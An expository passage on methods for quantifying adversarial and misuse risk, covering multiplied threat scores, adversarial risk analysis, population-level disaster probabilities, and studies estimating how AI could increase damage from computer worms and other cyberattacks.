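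This defence is reasonable, but it applies only to expected harm calculated from probabilities and losses. An agency that multiplies ratings from 1 to 5 hasn't calculated expected harm, so it can't rely on this defence unless it first decides what probability or loss each rating stands for.

Ezell and a co-author then responded to Brown and Cox's criticisms in a letter. They objected that toy examples didn't prove that the critics' methods would work at the scale of real terrorism risk analysis. They also thought it unfair to suggest that intelligence analysts do no better than chance, and pointed out that some crisis-warning systems had to meet high standards, such as 80% accuracy.

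Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, replied that one small example can disprove a general claim. If correlations can reverse a ranking of two sites, nobody can assume that the formula ranks real sites correctly. They also argued that attackers learn things the analysts don't know, and that nobody had shown that the formula produces better results than random choice.

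They answer the point about accuracy well by quoting an evaluation of the warning system that Ezell had cited. It found that a naive model could come close to the official standard by relying on what had happened before. If 10 of 100 countries are at war, and the next year one war ends and another begins in a different country, a model that predicts no change will be right about 98 countries. But it will miss both changes, which are the events people wanted warning of.

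The evidence that analysts judge poorly is weaker than Brown and Cox suggest. They cite Philip Tetlock's research on political forecasting as showing that expert judgements tend to be slightly less useful than random guesses. But Tetlock's experts forecast politics in general, often years ahead, without secret intelligence about a particular group. Some of them may have been worse forecasters than a good analyst, though some of their questions may also have been easier than an analyst's.

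Both sides are partly right. A counterexample refutes the claim that the formula always ranks risks correctly, but it can't settle whether the formula is "a useful first-order indicator", which depends on how well it usually ranks them. Settling that would require comparing its rankings with what happened in many real cases, which neither side did. Brown and Cox recommend simulation, optimisation and other established techniques, and call better risk analysis "easy", but they don't test those techniques against real attacks in their reply either. Cox's own 2012 simulations give the defenders a little support, since the simple formulas still achieved 60% or more of the possible risk reduction, though under conditions chosen to suit the formulas and with an accurate value for every factor.

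### What a score is good for

A score can help an agency decide which groups to study first. If it has 200 groups to consider and time to study 20, a group rated 1, 1, 2 can probably wait. The agency should rank the groups at least twice, once with the plain ratings and once with doubling. Groups near the top of both rankings deserve a proper study. Groups like A, whose position changes a lot between the two rankings, also deserve one, because their position depends on an assumption that nobody has checked.

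It also makes sense to show the individual ratings alongside their product. Suppose one analyst believes that a group wants something terrible but won't act, and rates it 4, 2, 3. Another believes that it wants something fairly ordinary and will go to great lengths to get it, and rates it 2, 4, 3. Both get 24, so anyone who saw only the totals would think the analysts agreed, when they should be arguing about the evidence.

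A total can also hide a mistake about one factor. Al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen tried to bring down an airliner over Detroit on Christmas Day 2009. American analysts had failed to recognise beforehand that the group meant to attack the United States, despite signs that it did. If they had rated its preferences 5, its willingness to attack America 1 and its resources 3, multiplying the ratings would have given 15. A willingness of 4 would have given 60. A reader shown only the total of 15 would have had no reason to question it, but a reader shown the separate ratings might have asked why a group that had been preparing attacks was rated 1 for willingness.

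Treating the score as a quantity is a mistake. A group that scores 60 isn't four times as dangerous as one that scores 15. The difference between 25 and 30 doesn't justify moving investigators from one actor to another, or arresting anyone. The score is also no basis for setting a budget, because it leaves out what the money would achieve.

To rank A and B, the assessor would have to replace the ratings with estimated probabilities. Suppose A has a 10% chance of trying to cause a disaster this year, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding if it tries. B has a 1 in 500 chance of trying, but a 20% chance of succeeding if it does. A's chance of causing a disaster this year is then 1 in 10,000, and B's is 4 in 10,000. If both disasters would do the same harm, B is four times as dangerous.

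## Working out what the actor would choose

To estimate that a sect has a 10% chance of attempting a disaster this year, an assessor has to know something about its chance of succeeding, because people are more likely to attempt things when they expect to succeed. A better tool may therefore make an actor more dangerous both by raising its success rate and by leading it to make more attempts.

### Intent depends on capability

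Suppose an actor values success at v, believes it has a chance p of succeeding, and pays a cost c for trying, in money, effort and the risk of prison. If it cares only about its average return, it tries when:

p × v > c

The same rule appears in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025), which argues that AI can both raise cybercriminals' chances of success and cut their costs.

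In a made-up case, an actor gives up 12 units of value by trying, and an analyst thinks v, the value of success to the actor, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The actor knows its own chance of success, but the analyst knows only that it is 0.1 or 0.3, and thinks these equally likely. If the chance is 0.1, the actor never tries, because v would have to be more than 120. If the chance is 0.3, the actor tries when v is more than 40, which the analyst expects in 60% of cases. Overall, the analyst expects the actor to try in 30% of cases and succeed in 9%.

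Then the actor gets a tool that raises a chance of 0.1 to 0.3, and a chance of 0.3 to 0.6. At 0.3 it tries in 60% of cases, and at 0.6 it needs success to be worth only 20, so it tries in 80%. It now tries in 70% of cases overall, and succeeds in:

½ × (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 33%

An analyst who updated the actor's capability but held its willingness at 30% would multiply 0.3 by the new average chance, 0.45, and predict success in 13.5% of cases. The actual rate is 33%. Some of the error comes from the correlation that Cox complained about, since the actor tries more often when its chances are good, but most of it comes from new attempts. Cases in which the actor would have tried anyway now contribute 18 percentage points to the success rate (0.3 × 0.6), and cases in which it previously would not have tried contribute the other 15.

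A tool can also increase the danger without improving anyone's chances of success. If it only halves the cost of trying, from 12 to 6, the actor tries in 60% of cases and succeeds in 14%. Because the actor decides by what it believes, even a useless tool can increase the danger if it has a good reputation. If the actor wrongly thinks the tool has raised its chances to 0.3 or 0.6, it will try in 70% of cases and succeed in 15%, up from 9%.

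*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), an illustrative argument that an AI assistant is safe to release, estimates the harm from misuse by assuming a fixed number of attempts a year, so it leaves out anyone who tries only because the assistant is available. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) instead measures "volume uplift", the number of attackers times the attempts per attacker with AI, divided by the same product without AI. The single actor in the example above has a volume uplift of 70/30, or about 2.3, and its successes rise by a factor of about 3.7.

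### Adversarial risk analysis

That example is a very small adversarial risk analysis, a method that derives the probability of an opponent's actions by modelling its decision with uncertain goals, beliefs and resources. Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, set out the general version. The analyst takes one side, usually the defender's. When the attacker can see the defences before he chooses, she works like this:

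1. List the defences d that she could adopt, the actions a open to the attacker (including doing nothing), and the possible outcomes s.
2. Estimate the probability of each outcome, p_D(s | d, a), and its value to her, u_D(d, a, s).
3. Write down the attacker's problem. Against defence d, he wants the action with the highest expected value to him, which is Σₛ p_A(s | d, a) × u_A(d, a, s). She doesn't know his goals u_A, his beliefs p_A or his resources, so she gives each a probability distribution.
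4. Have a computer draw one set of goals, beliefs and resources, find the best action for an attacker of that kind, and repeat this thousands of times. The share of draws in which action a comes out best is her estimate of p_D(a | d), the probability that he takes it.
5. Work out the expected value to her of each defence and choose the highest:

ψ_D(d) = Σₐ p_D(a | d) × Σₛ p_D(s | d, a) × u_D(d, a, s)

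For step 3, she can use the rankings of targets described earlier, or what the group has written about its aims.

Suppose the actor in the example has the tool, and a successful attack would cost the defender 100. She can spend 20 on guards, who would halve the actor's chance of success to 0.15 or 0.3. Without guards, her expected loss is 33. With them, the actor tries in only 40% of cases and succeeds in 10.5%, so her expected loss is 10.5 + 20 = 30.5, and the guards are worth hiring. If she had assumed that the actor would still try in 70% of cases, she would have expected it to succeed in 16.5% and put her loss at 36.5, so she would have decided against the guards. That would be the right decision if she were going to hide them, because hidden guards would stop some attacks but the actor would still try in 70% of cases.

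Banks and colleagues distinguish three kinds of uncertainty in such a problem. Aleatory uncertainty is the luck that remains once both sides have chosen, such as whether a guard looks up. Epistemic uncertainty is the analyst's ignorance of the opponent's goals, beliefs and resources. Concept uncertainty is the analyst's ignorance of how the opponent makes decisions, which may be by calculation, habit or coin toss. A good informant could reduce epistemic and concept uncertainty, but not aleatory uncertainty.

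Threats that aren't aimed at a particular target don't require a model of anyone's choices. *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (Rios Insua, Couce-Vieira and colleagues, 2019) applies the method to a Spanish document-management firm with 60 staff and 90 computers. It treats fires as accidents, along with ordinary computer viruses, which spread so widely that infection is a matter of luck for the firm. But a competitor might also flood the firm's website with traffic to win its customers. For that threat, the paper models the competitor's decision, so the probability of an attack depends on which protections the firm buys.

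### Guessing what the other side will guess

If the attacker can't see the defences, he has to guess them, and the defender has to guess his guess. Level-k reasoning is one way to keep this manageable. A level-0 smuggler ignores the guard and uses the north road 70% of the time out of habit. A level-1 guard expects this and watches the north road. A level-2 smuggler expects her to be there and goes south, and a level-3 guard anticipates that and watches the south road.

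In principle this reasoning never ends, but Banks and colleagues cite experiments in which people rarely reason beyond level 2, except in highly structured games such as chess. The guard can also consider more than one level. If she thinks the smuggler is equally likely to be at level 0 or level 2, the chance that he goes south is ½ × 30% + ½ × 100% = 65%, and she should watch the south road. Each extra level requires more estimates of what one side believes about the other. When she has nothing left to base them on, she can stop and spread the probability evenly.

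The standard solution in classical game theory is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which neither side could do better by changing only its own. In equilibrium, if the two roads are otherwise alike, the guard and the smuggler each choose a road at random, with equal chances. The usual analysis assumes common knowledge, meaning that both sides know each other's aims and odds, and each knows that the other knows. John Harsanyi relaxed this assumption in 1967 by letting each player have a private "type", but the players still had to agree on how probable each type was, which a police force and a terrorist group are unlikely to do.

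Adversarial risk analysis needs only the defender's own beliefs, so she can exploit what she knows about the actor. A guard who has noticed the smuggler's habit catches him 70% of the time by watching the north road, compared with half the time if she plays the equilibrium strategy. But a smuggler who works out where she is standing can always avoid her, whereas the equilibrium strategy catches half of all smugglers whatever they do.

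Banks and colleagues show that a game of Harsanyi's kind gives the defender the same answer as adversarial risk analysis when the attacker sees the defence before acting. In that case, adversarial risk analysis mainly adds a procedure for deciding which types of attacker to include and how likely each one is.

### An employee who attacks his employer

Joshi, Rios and Rios (2019), in *Insider threat modeling*, applied the method to an invented organisation with a malicious employee. The organisation chooses between software that detects unusual activity, security training, and random audits. The employee sees this choice and launches a small, medium or large attack. The attack succeeds or fails, and the organisation may find out who was behind it. The organisation then makes a major upgrade to its defences, a minor one or none.

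Joshi and colleagues first filled in the probability of each attack with figures that stood for the organisation's intuition. Then they replaced these with probabilities from a simulation of the employee's decision, using 1,000 draws. The last two columns show the expected value of each defence to the organisation, so higher is better:

| Defence | Chance of a large attack, by intuition | Chance of a large attack, by simulation | Value, by intuition | Value, by simulation |
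|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection software | 5% | 84% | −9.9 | 8.8 |
| Training | 20% | 31% | −7.6 | −10.7 |
| Random audits | 10% | 70% | −56.8 | −48.2 |

The best defence changes from training to detection software. The organisation and the employee don't have to agree about anything. For example, the organisation would always choose a minor upgrade after an attack, but it believes the employee usually expects no upgrade after a failed attack.

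Joshi and colleagues meant the employee to prefer success, but with their inputs for the detection software, he prefers large attacks to fail. On a scale from −100 to 100, a large attack is worth about −52 to him if it succeeds and about 81 if it fails. This is because they also made him dread an upgrade, and expect one after almost any large attack that succeeds but seldom after one that fails. So the simulated employee tends to choose large attacks *because* they will probably fail. That is good for the organisation, since in this model it loses no more from a large successful attack than from a small one.

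All the numbers are illustrative, and a real organisation might choose better ones. But an analyst could easily miss a mistake like this because the final table looks reasonable. Before buying the software, she should ask why the simulated attacker has the preferences he does, and whether modest changes to the inputs would change the decision. Joshi and colleagues think this kind of robustness check is necessary, and wrote that nobody had yet developed it for adversarial risk analysis.

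### Attackers who do their own research

Rankings of likely attacks have a further problem if the attacker can read them. Brown and Cox imagine that experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who sees the list avoids the top two, because the defender will have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they probably won't work. He chooses the third, which makes the ranking wrong. Another attacker, who has no idea what would work, tries whatever the experts rate most likely to succeed. His choice makes the ranking correct, but a random ranking would have been just as accurate.

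A defender can avoid both problems by keeping the ranking secret, but secrecy doesn't help if the attacker learns something the defender doesn't know. In Brown and Cox's main example, the attacker has the resources for only one of two attacks, A or B. Both sides know that A has a 30% chance of succeeding and B a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect one target heavily, which cuts the deaths from a successful attack there to 100,000, or protect both lightly, which cuts them to 200,000 at either target.

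B looks like the better bet for the attacker, so the obvious plan is to protect B heavily. But suppose he can investigate B beforehand and find out whether it would work. With a 60% chance he finds that it would, and attacks B. Otherwise he turns to A, which has a 30% chance of succeeding. The expected number of lives saved is:

- protecting B heavily: 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000
- protecting both lightly: 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000

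The defender estimated the two success chances correctly, but the plan she based on them would still lead to 36,000 deaths on average because she had left out what the attacker could learn.

If she doesn't know what he can find out, Brown and Cox advise her not to settle on one probability for each attack. She should list all the probabilities consistent with what she knows, which they call an uncertainty set, and choose the defence whose worst result is least bad. Their example has three cases. The expected deaths, worked out from their figures, are:

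| | He can research neither | He can research B | He can research both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that he attacks A | 0% | 40% | 30% |
| Chance that he attacks B | 100% | 60% | 42% |
| Deaths if she protects A heavily | 600,000 | 612,000 | 450,000 |
| Deaths if she protects B heavily | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Deaths if she protects both lightly | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

Protecting both lightly has the lowest worst-case death toll, at 144,000. But if the attacker can't do any research, it results in 60,000 more deaths than protecting B heavily.

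An analyst using adversarial risk analysis would put probabilities on the columns instead. If she is sure that he can't research A, she should protect B heavily if she thinks it more than 37.5% likely that he can't research B either. Brown and Cox would fairly reply that she may have no basis for such a number. But someone also has to decide which cases belong in the uncertainty set, and a single far-fetched case can determine the choice.

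An attacker's ability to research both attacks can increase the defender's risk. Brown and Cox also claim that the risk is lowest in this case, because the attacker gives up if neither attack would work. He attacks in 72% of cases instead of every time, but all his attacks succeed, compared with 60% for an attacker who can't do any research. Expected deaths therefore rise from 120,000 to 144,000 in the bottom row of the table.

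Their last example concerns past records:

| | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite members | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary members | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| Everyone | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Both kinds of member do better with B, and A's overall record looks good only because the elite nearly always chose it. A defender who has only the bottom row will therefore protect against A. If the new protection pushes members towards B, Brown and Cox expect their success rate to nearly double. This assumes that the elite would keep succeeding 91% of the time with B, which is doubtful. They tried it only 11 times, perhaps only when it was unusually easy.

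### Actors who do not calculate

An actor with strange goals can still be good at pursuing them. An assassin who hopes that the police will kill him may prefer a heavily guarded target, and an analyst can represent this by assuming that he places a high value on being shot. The method works less well for people who don't weigh their options at all. For example, Aum Shinrikyo released a product that had already failed in tests, which is hard to explain as a careful calculation.

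For an opponent who acts from habit, Banks and colleagues suggest using his record:

P(action i) = (αᵢ + xᵢ) / Σⱼ (αⱼ + xⱼ)

Here xᵢ is how often the actor has taken action i before, and αᵢ is a starting weight that keeps untried actions from getting a probability of zero. Suppose a group has attacked embassies six times, barracks three times and airports never. With starting weights of 1, the probabilities for its next attack are 58%, 33% and 8%. These figures don't change when somebody puts guards around the embassies, so they are right only for an actor who chooses out of habit.

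The analyst can also average over several kinds of opponent. Suppose she has guarded the embassies and thinks the group is equally likely to follow habit, choose at random or calculate. The chance that it attacks an airport might be 8% in the first case, 33% in the second and 60% in the third, which averages to about 34%. This method accounts for her uncertainty about how the group decides, but she still has to describe each kind of opponent and estimate how likely it is.

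Many models instead assume that people miscalculate, making small mistakes more often than large ones. A common version is the logit rule, in which the probability of an action is proportional to e^(λU), where U is the action's value to the actor. When λ is zero, the actor chooses at random, and as λ grows, he comes closer to always choosing the best action.

The attacker's errors may not fit the logit formula. *Beyond Best Response* (2026) tested errors that followed a bell curve instead, and a defender who planned for logit errors still did better than one who planned for a perfectly rational attacker. This advantage depended on the errors being smooth and spread out, so it may not carry over to an attacker who makes the same large mistake every time.

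### How well the predictions have turned out

*Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* (Gomez, Rios and colleagues, 2024) reports the best direct test of the method, in which members of the public predicted decisions unrelated to violence. In April 2019, 96 people in a Spanish laboratory predicted whether Theresa May, then Britain's prime minister, would call an election in the next 30 days, whether the head of Coca-Cola would announce a marijuana-based drink in that time, and whether the tennis player Rafael Nadal would enter a hard-court competition. Participants earned more if they forecast well.

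For each question, they first estimated the probability directly. They then gave the lowest chance of success at which the person would act, and the chance of success they thought the person really had. The researchers combined the last two answers by four rules. Suppose a participant thought that May would call an election only with at least a 60% chance of winning, and that she really had a 40% chance:

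| Rule | Forecast that she calls an election |
|---|---|
| Strict maximising: she acts only if 40% is above 60% | 0% |
| Adversarial risk analysis, with uncertainty about the gap between the two answers (here, a standard deviation of 20 points) | 16% |
| Ratio: 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6) | 40% |
| Logit, with λ = 1 | 45% |

Gomez and colleagues scored each forecast by its squared error, known as the Brier score. A perfect forecast scores 0, a completely wrong one scores 1, and anyone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

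Strict maximising, which treats the opponent as a perfect calculator, did worse than the participants' direct forecasts because it always gives an extreme answer. The other three rules allow for uncertainty about the opponent. They did better than the direct forecasts and performed about equally well.

The three successful rules may have helped by pulling forecasts towards 50%, though, rather than by modelling the opponent. All three tend to do this, and it improves the average score of people who are too confident. With λ = 1, the logit rule can't produce a forecast below 27% or above 73%, whatever the participant believes, and it did at least as well as the others. The rules also seemed to help the worst forecasters and harm the best. A fairer test would also have compared the rules with direct forecasts moved towards 50% by a similar amount.

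Even after the improvement, about half the forecasts scored worse than 0.25. Gomez and colleagues got a better score, 0.194, by averaging only the participants whose answers were consistent on all three questions. But the experiment had only three outcomes for its 288 forecasts, so a different decision by Nadal could have changed the results considerably.

Some of the evidence comes from simulations. In *Adversarial Graph Traversal* (2026), a traveller crosses a network of routes while an opponent tries to reduce her gains, and she does better when she uses adversarial risk analysis. The researchers also designed the opponent, so the result can't show whether real insurgents behave as the simulated opponent does.

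The method is also hard to use on large problems. El-Amine (2021), in *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models*, counted the calculations needed for an exact solution when two sides divide their resources among several targets. Two targets take about a million calculations, three take 4 billion, and five take 10 quadrillion. Approximations can greatly reduce the number of calculations, but most published examples are small enough to avoid the problem.

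Game-theoretic models have been used more in practice. In 2007, Los Angeles airport began using ARMOR, a system that randomises patrols on the assumption that an attacker will watch them before choosing a terminal. *AI for Social Impact* (2020) explains that ARMOR is hard to evaluate because attacks on airports are so rare that a year without one gives almost no evidence of whether the patrols work.

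Fare evasion is common enough that researchers can test patrol schedules against it. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016) reports a field experiment with TRUSTS, a system that schedules patrols to catch people travelling without tickets. The TRUSTS schedules did significantly better than random ones, even though officers could adjust the random ones to what they saw. Fare evaders travel often, lose little when caught and can try again the next morning. A terrorist group planning a single attack has far more reason to study the patrols first, and the researchers could not run a controlled experiment on such a group.

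## Estimating the danger from many actors

An analyst can study a terrorist group or a hostile state individually, but not everyone who might release a computer virus, because there may be a million such people and she doesn't know who they are. She has to estimate how many there are, how often they would try, and how often they would succeed.

### Two formulas for a population

The harm to expect in a year is a product:

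expected harm = actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × harm per success

If 5,000 criminals make two attempts each, 0.5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs its victim $3 million, the total expected loss is 5,000 × 2 × 0.005 × $3 million = $150 million. A new tool can raise any of the four factors.

For fraud, which happens all the time, this total is usually what an official needs. For a disaster that nobody would survive, she needs the chance that it happens at all. If N actors act independently, and each has a chance p of succeeding this year, then:

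P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If each of N actors independently has a chance p of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p at 1 in 10,000, that chance is 9.5% for 1,000 actors and over 99.9% for 100,000. Yet police would be unlikely to open a file on any one of these actors, because each alone has so small a chance of causing a disaster.

### Uncertainty that all the actors share

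That formula assumes that one actor's success tells us nothing about another's. Often the biggest unknown is the same for all of them, such as whether a certain method works. Suppose analysts think there is a 10% chance that it works, in which case each actor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, and a 90% chance that it doesn't, in which case nobody can succeed. The average chance per actor is still 1 in 10,000, but the chance of a disaster is now 0.1 × (1 − 0.999^N):

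| | 1,000 actors | 100,000 actors |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one success, if the actors are independent | 9.5% | over 99.9% |
| Chance of at least one success, if they share the unknown | 6.3% | 10% |
| Expected number of successes, in both cases | 0.1 | 10 |

With 100,000 independent actors, there would be about ten successes in a typical year. If the actors' success instead depends on the shared unknown, there is a 90% chance of no successes and a 10% chance of about a hundred. The average is ten in both cases, so an analyst who reports only the average leaves out most of what an official would want to know.

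Uncertainty about which actors are dangerous doesn't have this effect. If one actor in ten has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster, the rest have none, and nobody knows which are which, the chance of a disaster with 1,000 actors goes back to 9.5%. So the analyst has to ask why she is uncertain about p, as well as how uncertain she is.

Whether the actors' chances of success are independent affects what a government should do. Suppose it could persuade nine-tenths of the 100,000 actors to give up. If their chances are independent, the chance of a disaster falls from near certainty to 63%. If they all depend on the same unknown, whether the method works, the chance stays at 10%, because 10,000 people are still more than enough to cause a disaster with a working method. In that case, the government would do better to make the method fail or keep its ingredients away from everyone.

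It also affects what she can learn from a quiet year. With 100,000 independent actors, a year without a disaster should happen about once in 22,000 years, so if she sees one, her estimate of p is almost certainly wrong. With the shared unknown, a quiet year is likely, and it is very strong evidence that the method doesn't work. That evidence is out of date once somebody improves the method.

### Bostrom's argument about the few

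The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known argument about large populations in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He imagines that physics allowed anyone to make a nuclear weapon at home from ordinary materials. Most people would never destroy a city with one, but motives vary so much that a few people among billions would, even if the consequences for themselves were terrible. He calls these people the "apocalyptic residual".

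The argument doesn't require a good estimate of how many willing people there are. One person in ten million would be 800 people worldwide. With so many actors, somebody will be willing, and the only remaining uncertainty is common to all of them: whether such a weapon exists and is within ordinary people's reach. In the table, the 10% chance with 100,000 actors is the chance that the method works.

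The argument is weaker when the weapon takes rare skills, because the few people willing to use it may not be able to. If one person in 10,000 has the skills, and willing people are as likely to have them as anyone else, there is only about an 8% chance that any of the 800 willing people has them. If a tool gave the skills to one person in 100 without changing what anyone wanted, the expected number of people both willing and able would rise from 0.08 to 8, and there would almost certainly be at least one.

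### The study of computer worms

The reverse of this change has already happened with computer worms, which are programs that copy themselves from machine to machine. Between 1998 and 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands or millions of computers. Such attacks became rare after Microsoft and other companies improved their email filters and security updates. Most hackers could no longer carry them out, though their intentions had probably not improved.

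*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), examines what would happen if AI gave them back the ability. It covers only worms that wipe, lock or corrupt data. The two worst on record, WannaCry and NotPetya, appeared in 2017, soon after somebody leaked hacking tools developed by the US National Security Agency. Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry caused roughly $1 billion in damage and NotPetya roughly $10 billion.

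They call such tools "elite exploits". These work against very widely used software, give the attacker control of the machine, and don't need the victim to click on anything. Making one is much harder than building the rest of a worm, which is why the leak mattered so much.

The study divides actors into five classes, following RAND's categories, and calculates for each class i:

pᵢ = capabilityᵢ × willingnessᵢ

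Capability is the probability that an actor in the class could launch such a worm within a year. Willingness is the probability that at least one actor in the class would launch one if it could. The chance of an attack is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₅). Multiplying that by the damage gives the expected damage from the first big attack. Halstead and Righetti left out later attacks because the first might frighten companies into better security or inspire imitators, and they could not tell which.

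They made their own estimates and, with the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed cybersecurity experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. In the first wave, 21 people responded, 8 of them experts. In the second wave, 17 did, and only 4 were experts. The table gives median estimates, and those of the experts and superforecasters come from the second wave:

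| Class | Approximate number | Willing: authors | Willing: experts | Willing: super­forecasters | Can make an elite exploit: authors | Can make one: experts | Can make one: super­forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists | 1 million | 99% | 90% | 99% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Professional hackers working alone | 10,000–100,000 | 85% | 85% | 99% | 0.1% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Teams of about ten | 100–1,000 | 4% | 60% | 90% | 6% | 1% | 25% |
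| Lesser cyber powers, such as North Korea | 10–50 | 4% | 57% | 18% | 33% | 27% | 70% |
| Leading cyber powers | 5 | 3% | 35% | 5% | 95% | 94% | 95% |

Willingness tends to fall as capability rises. This is partly a matter of numbers, since somebody among a million hobbyists will want to do almost anything. States also have more to lose, because a worm is hard to control and may come back to hurt the country that released it. (NotPetya, which Russia aimed at Ukraine, damaged Russian companies too.)

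The largest disagreement is about teams of ten. Halstead and Righetti think criminal gangs avoid this kind of attention. The gang behind the Conficker worm of 2008 infected about 10 million machines and then hardly used them, apparently because the worm had become too notorious. They also think North Korea has found better ways to make money than attacks like WannaCry, which brought in at most about $250,000. A single targeted theft from Bangladesh's central bank brought in $81 million. The experts and superforecasters were much less sure that such actors would hold back.

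There is more agreement about capability, but some of it is not independent. Halstead and Righetti moved their own estimates for teams of ten and lesser cyber powers towards those of the respondents because the evidence was ambiguous. Individual estimates also varied widely around the medians. Some experts gave the lesser powers a 1 to 5% chance of being able to make an elite exploit, and others gave them more than 50%.

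These disagreements change the answer a lot. For the leading powers, the authors' medians give 0.95 × 0.03, or just under 3% a year, assuming that such states could certainly do the rest of the work. Adding the other classes brings the chance of an attack to about 4%. The same calculation gives about 38% with the experts' medians, mostly because of the leading powers, and about 26% with the superforecasters' medians, mostly because of gangs and lesser powers. Multiplying medians is cruder than the study's simulations, but those also showed substantial disagreement about which actors the danger comes from.

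### What the study predicts if AI can make the exploits

Respondents then imagined that a trial at the end of 2025 had found that AI enables a quarter of professional hackers to develop elite exploits in three months of full-time work. They were to assume that anyone could download the AI and that it had no safeguards. In the first wave, they also estimated the overall risk directly:

| Median estimate for 2026 | Without further progress in AI | With AI that can make elite exploits |
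|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm that does at least $10 billion of damage: experts | about 12% | 41% |
| The same: superforecasters | about 5% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all such worms: experts | $15 billion | $67 billion |
| The same: superforecasters | $10 billion | $33 billion |

The model that multiplies willingness, capability and damage predicts that the AI would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first attack. Halstead and Righetti chose the range for damage themselves, with an upper limit of about $150 billion, rather than asking the respondents.

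They don't believe the dollar figures in the middle column, because the attacks since 2009 suggest average damage of about $1 billion a year. The difficulty of judging very small probabilities may explain part of the gap. The median expert gave a 0.095% chance of damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, which by itself adds between $1 billion and $9.5 billion to the expected damage. Few people can tell whether they believe a chance is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000, but here the difference changes the expected damage by billions of dollars.

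A more basic problem with how the model treats the number of actors is that, for simplicity, it assumes everyone in a class has the same capability, so a 2% capability means a 2% chance that the whole class can do it. This is the most extreme form of the shared unknown. Suppose 100 professional hackers are willing to attack, and each has a 2% chance of being able to. The chance that at least one of them can is 2% if they are all able or all unable together, but 87% if their abilities are independent. The truth is somewhere in between, and the AI scenario, in which a quarter of the hackers can make the exploits and the rest can't, implies that their abilities differ. Halstead and Righetti acknowledge in a footnote that a separate term for the number of actors might have been better.

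The median respondent thought the risk would be lower if the AI company kept the model on its own servers and trained it to refuse such requests, mainly because this would stop less skilled actors. But many worried that a sophisticated group would steal the model and sell exploits to others, so that one theft could give the same ability to everyone with the money to buy it.

The respondents' forecasts of when AI would reach this level were probably too late. The median superforecaster expected it in 2029 or 2030, and the median expert in 2031 or 2032 (the study gives both years for each group). In early 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 produced working exploits for a set of flaws in the Firefox browser only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic reports that its Claude Mythos model produced 181 a few months later. Halstead and Righetti don't think AI has met their bar, since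 Anthropic has not released Mythos to the public without strong safeguards, and expert teams with large computing budgets got these results. But they find it hard to rule out that ordinary hackers with unrestricted access to such a model would meet it, and they now call the forecasts conservative.

### SaferAI's six steps and nine models

The worm study covers one kind of attack and one imagined level of AI. SaferAI, a non-profit organisation, has tried to build a procedure that works for many attacks and updates as AI improves. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out six steps:

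1. Choose scenarios that between them represent most of the danger. Each combines a type of actor, a type of target and a type of attack.
2. Break each scenario into four factors: the number of actors, their attempts per year, the chance that an attempt gets through every stage, and the damage if it does.
3. Estimate each factor for attackers who don't use AI.
4. Choose measurable signs of what AI can do, such as scores on standard tests.
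5. Ask specialists how each factor would change if attackers had an AI with a given score.
6. Combine the answers by simulation, drawing values from the ranges the specialists gave, to produce a range of possible damage.

The result can be a claim such as "if a model scores above X, we are 90% confident that expected damage will exceed $1 billion a year". Murray and colleagues argue that a precise claim is easier to prove wrong than a statement that risk will increase "significantly". If the prediction is ten times the damage and nothing happens, everyone can see that it was wrong.

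*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, including ransomware (locking a victim's files for money) and disruption of infrastructure. For one scenario, nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates, discussed their differences, and estimated again. That took eight weeks and cost about $10,000, so for the other scenarios SaferAI used language models to simulate the experts, and a human expert checked for implausible answers.

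In seven of the nine scenarios, expected damage is higher when attackers have the best AI of late 2025 than when they don't. An AI that could do every task in the two chosen tests would raise expected damage much further. The models don't consistently predict that AI helps weak attackers more than strong ones, or that it increases damage mainly through one of the four factors.

The human experts disagreed far more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chance of success. One reason is that a probability can't go above 100%, while nobody knows the upper limit on how many people might take up crime. The language models gave probabilities similar to the humans', but their estimates of quantities were often much lower and their ranges were narrower. For the eight scenarios that only the language models estimated, the totals may therefore be too low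 and the ranges too narrow. SaferAI has not yet tested any of the nine risk models against real incidents, and it advises against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

### Many narrow questions or one overall estimate

Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, doubted that multiplying dozens of narrow estimates produces a better overall estimate. He would instead show experts the AI system, tell them everything known about it, and ask how much damage to expect in a year. They could build their own models if that helped, and he thought they should explain their reasoning so that others could check it. He expected their overall answers to be more accurate than the multiplied estimates, especially when they knew much more about the system than its test scores.

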